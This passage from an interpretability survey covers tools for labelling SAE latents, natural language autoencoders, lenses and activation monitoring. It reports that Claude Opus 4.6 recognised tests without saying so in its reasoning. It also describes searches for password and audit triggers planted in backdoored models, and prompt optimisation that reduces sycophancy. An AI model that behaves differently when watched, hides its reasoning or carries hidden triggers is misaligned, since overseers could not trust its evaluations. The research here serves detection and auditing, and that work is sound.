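h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) v.

The copy first learned to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels. It then wrote several labels for each new latent, and another model wrote texts from each label. The activations on these texts showed which label worked best, and further training taught the copy to prefer that label to a plausible one that worked less well.

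This reward is almost the same as the test in the table, so SAEExplainer's high scores there are not surprising. Its lead was less consistent on a second measure, how well a label captures the inputs that activate the latent. It came first in five of six combinations of model and layer, but two of those leads were under half a point. Training also takes extra computation, and He and colleagues tested only explainers with the same architecture as the model under study. But once trained, the explainer can label any number of latents without a new search.

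Activation Oracles, introduced in 2025, are also models that take activations as input, but learn to answer arbitrary questions about them. In the table, they scored no higher than Neuronpedia's default labels, although the test covers only a small part of what they can do.

These tools can describe a fixed direction, while a related approach describes the whole activation vector at one point in a text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second turns the description back into a vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the new vector is close to the original. The reward does not explicitly require the description to be readable or true, but the descriptions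 became more informative during training.

Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, in 10 of 16 evaluations the descriptions indicated more than 5 per cent of the time that the model recognised it was being tested. In most of those 10, the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned being tested.

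The method suits someone who has a puzzling answer from a model and wants to know what the model represented while producing it. Activation maximisation instead starts from a unit and looks for inputs that excite it. One could feed a unit's direction into the first copy to get a description, but a direction on its own differs from the vectors that ordinary text produces, so the description might be unreliable and would need testing on new sentences.

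A lens is a faster tool. It converts an activation vector into concepts by multiplying it by a single matrix for that layer, so it can be applied to every token as the model runs. The Jacobian lens gets its matrix by averaging gradients over many token positions, some of which are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each, and combines these matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the poor ones. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

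Activation maximisation is badly suited to monitoring, where speed matters, because it takes more than a minute per unit and gives no information about the text a model is processing. Monitoring has become more important to Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which Lindsey says makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

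Other researchers still want to study individual units, and some are returning to neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that neurons in early image networks were confusing mostly because of fixable problems, including the networks' architecture and weak tools. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles", which treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately, have one main job. If this is right, neurons in large models are better targets for activation maximisation than the older evidence suggests, and researchers could use them without an SAE. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers Cammarata's essay an important contribution but thinks it overstates some results. He notes that the figures behind the apparent rise in interpretable neurons, from 1.7 to 90 per cent, aren't directly comparable.

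For a published SAE latent, it makes sense to start with the corpus examples and a label from a strong model, then measure how strongly texts written from the label activate the latent. If they activate it about as strongly as the corpus examples, a search will probably add little. If they hardly activate it, or if two themes always occur together in the corpus examples, a search is worth running. It can find a text with only one of the themes, which a larger corpus of the same kind might not contain. For a new direction, a search is a reasonable first step if there are no stored activations.

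### Searching for hidden triggers

Sometimes researchers describe a unit only to help them find an input that changes a model's behaviour. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer questions wrongly after a password. EPO found a one-token password in only about 5 per cent of cases and never found a longer one.

Trying every token is a better way to find a one-token password than searching with gradients. Gemma has 256,000 tokens, so we could put each one in front of a question and check the answer. With 50-token prompts and the same assumptions about computing speed as before, this takes about 17 minutes per question. Repeating it with several questions should separate the password from tokens that cause an occasional mistake. For two-token passwords, the same approach would take more than eight years per question, so a better search method would be valuable.

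When part of a password brings no reward, a direction inside the model can be an easier target, as an invented trigger of three words shows:

| Trigger words in the text | Rise in the score of wrong answers | Activation along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 |

A search along the direction gets a higher score with each of the three words it finds, whereas a search on the wrong answers gets no signal until all three are present.

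This may be why searching along a probe's direction worked almost every time on Graham and colleagues' model with the audit trigger, although searching on the model's answers had failed. A probe needs examples of the trigger, but it could help an auditor who already has a few suspicious logs find other texts with the same effect. An SAE latent that responds to audits might do the same without labelled examples, but someone would first have to identify it.

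Optimised text can also cause the behaviour without matching its trigger. Texts from EPO and GCG caused some wrong answers even in the models with longer passwords, though fewer than the real triggers did. Such a text is evidence that the model can be made to fail, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger, because an unrelated distraction can also cause wrong answers.

### Prompts that change a model's behaviour

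Saini and colleagues used the search to make models less sycophantic. They compared two ways of choosing a direction v for this behaviour. RESGA takes the difference between the average activations on examples with and without it, and SAEGA combines the directions of 20 SAE latents. Both search for an eight-token prompt that maximises

−(e · v) / ‖e‖,

where e is the activation vector after the model has read the prompt together with a question. They included many different questions in the search so that the prompt would not depend on one of them.

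The table shows how often each model preferred the sycophantic one of two answers. A value of 50 per cent means that it favoured neither:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Prompt written by hand | 70.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Prompt revised by GPT-4o (ProTeGi) | 54.8% | 56.1% | 71.5% |
| Direction added to the activations | 54.5% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
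| RESGA | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% |
| SAEGA | 49.8% | 50.0% | 70.7% |
| Search with a random direction | 74.1% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Search with random token swaps | 68.0% | 71.7% | 76.0% |

The last two rows test whether the main parts of the method are necessary. The models remained about as sycophantic as before when the direction was random, and sycophancy fell much less with random swaps than with gradient-guided ones. The second result is good evidence that the gradient contributes to the search.

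Gradient search has a smaller advantage over asking a language model for a prompt. ProTeGi has GPT-4o criticise and rewrite the current prompt, which needs no access to the model's activations. Saini and colleagues also tested two other behaviours, giving false answers and preferring short-term rewards. Averaged over all three behaviours and all three models, the rate of unwanted answers was 45.8 per cent for RESGA, 46.4 per cent for SAEGA and 47.4 per cent for ProTeGi. For Qwen's preference for short-term rewards, the rate was 21.0 per cent with ProTeGi and 38.5 per cent with RESGA. A hand-written prompt gave Qwen its lowest rate of false answers. The gradient search worked on 100 prompts for 1,000 steps, so it is sensible to try hand-written and model-written prompts first.

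A model could have a sycophancy rate of 50 per cent because it ignores the user's opinion and considers the question, or because it picks answers at random. Saini and colleagues checked that the prompts hardly changed how well the models predicted Wikipedia text. This makes general damage unlikely, but it doesn't show that the models answered the questions sensibly.

A prompt works without access to the model's internals, unlike adding a direction to the activations. It may also disturb the model less. About 50 SAE latents were normally active at each token. Adding a direction raised this to more than 150, while SAEGA's prompts kept it between 50 and 60.

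The strongest prompts were often incoherent and mixed several languages. Starting from a readable sentence helped, but a readable result can still be hard to explain. The prompt "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully." gave a sycophancy rate of 71.2 per cent. The search changed it to "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which reduced the rate to 51.7 per cent. The two prompts mean nearly the same thing, so their meaning can't account for most of the difference.
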